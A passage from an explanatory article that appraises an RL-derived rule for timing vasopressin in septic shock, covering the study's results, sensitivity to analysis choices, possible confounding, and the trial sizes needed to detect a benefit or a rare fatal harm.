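*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of a narrower question, when to start vasopressin. Doctors may add this drug if the standard vasopressor, norepinephrine, isn't enough. The researchers used RL to develop a rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 others. Each hour, the learner chose only whether to start the drug. Its reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function and other measurements.

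The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin earlier, at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

This is stronger evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, because there is only one decision to match at each step and the result held across several independent datasets. The result still depends on the method of analysis. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction in the odds was 9% and no longer statistically significant. There was also no significant reduction with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole effect if it increased both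 the chance of departing from the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. Doctors' impressions of a patient could plausibly be such a factor.

*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this timing rule, so they don't refute it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians.

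The main results cover deaths, kidney support and ventilation, but not the number of harmful recommendations. Under the rule, about 5,700 more of the 10,217 patients would receive vasopressin. If the drug caused a fatal complication in one of every 1,000 of them, about six more people would die, which would be very hard to detect among the group's 4,147 deaths. If the rule reduces mortality by as much as the analysis indicates, accepting that risk would be reasonable, but doctors would still want to know which patients should not get the drug.

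### What a clinical trial could detect

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective, and calls for prospective studies focused on safety. Researchers can study part of the problem without risk to patients. For example, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* uses 24 patient scenarios to examine how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors' prescriptions. Such experiments can help show whether doctors would recognize bad advice or follow it.

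Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs randomized trials before doctors use it at the bedside. If 40% of patients die under ordinary care and the rule reduces the odds of death by 19%, a trial with about 1,500 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A trial would need about 3.8 million patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting one additional death per 1,000 patients. A trial of realistic size could therefore show that a policy saves lives on average and still miss a rare fatal mistake. To find such mistakes, researchers would have to record every dangerous recommendation and have doctors review each death.
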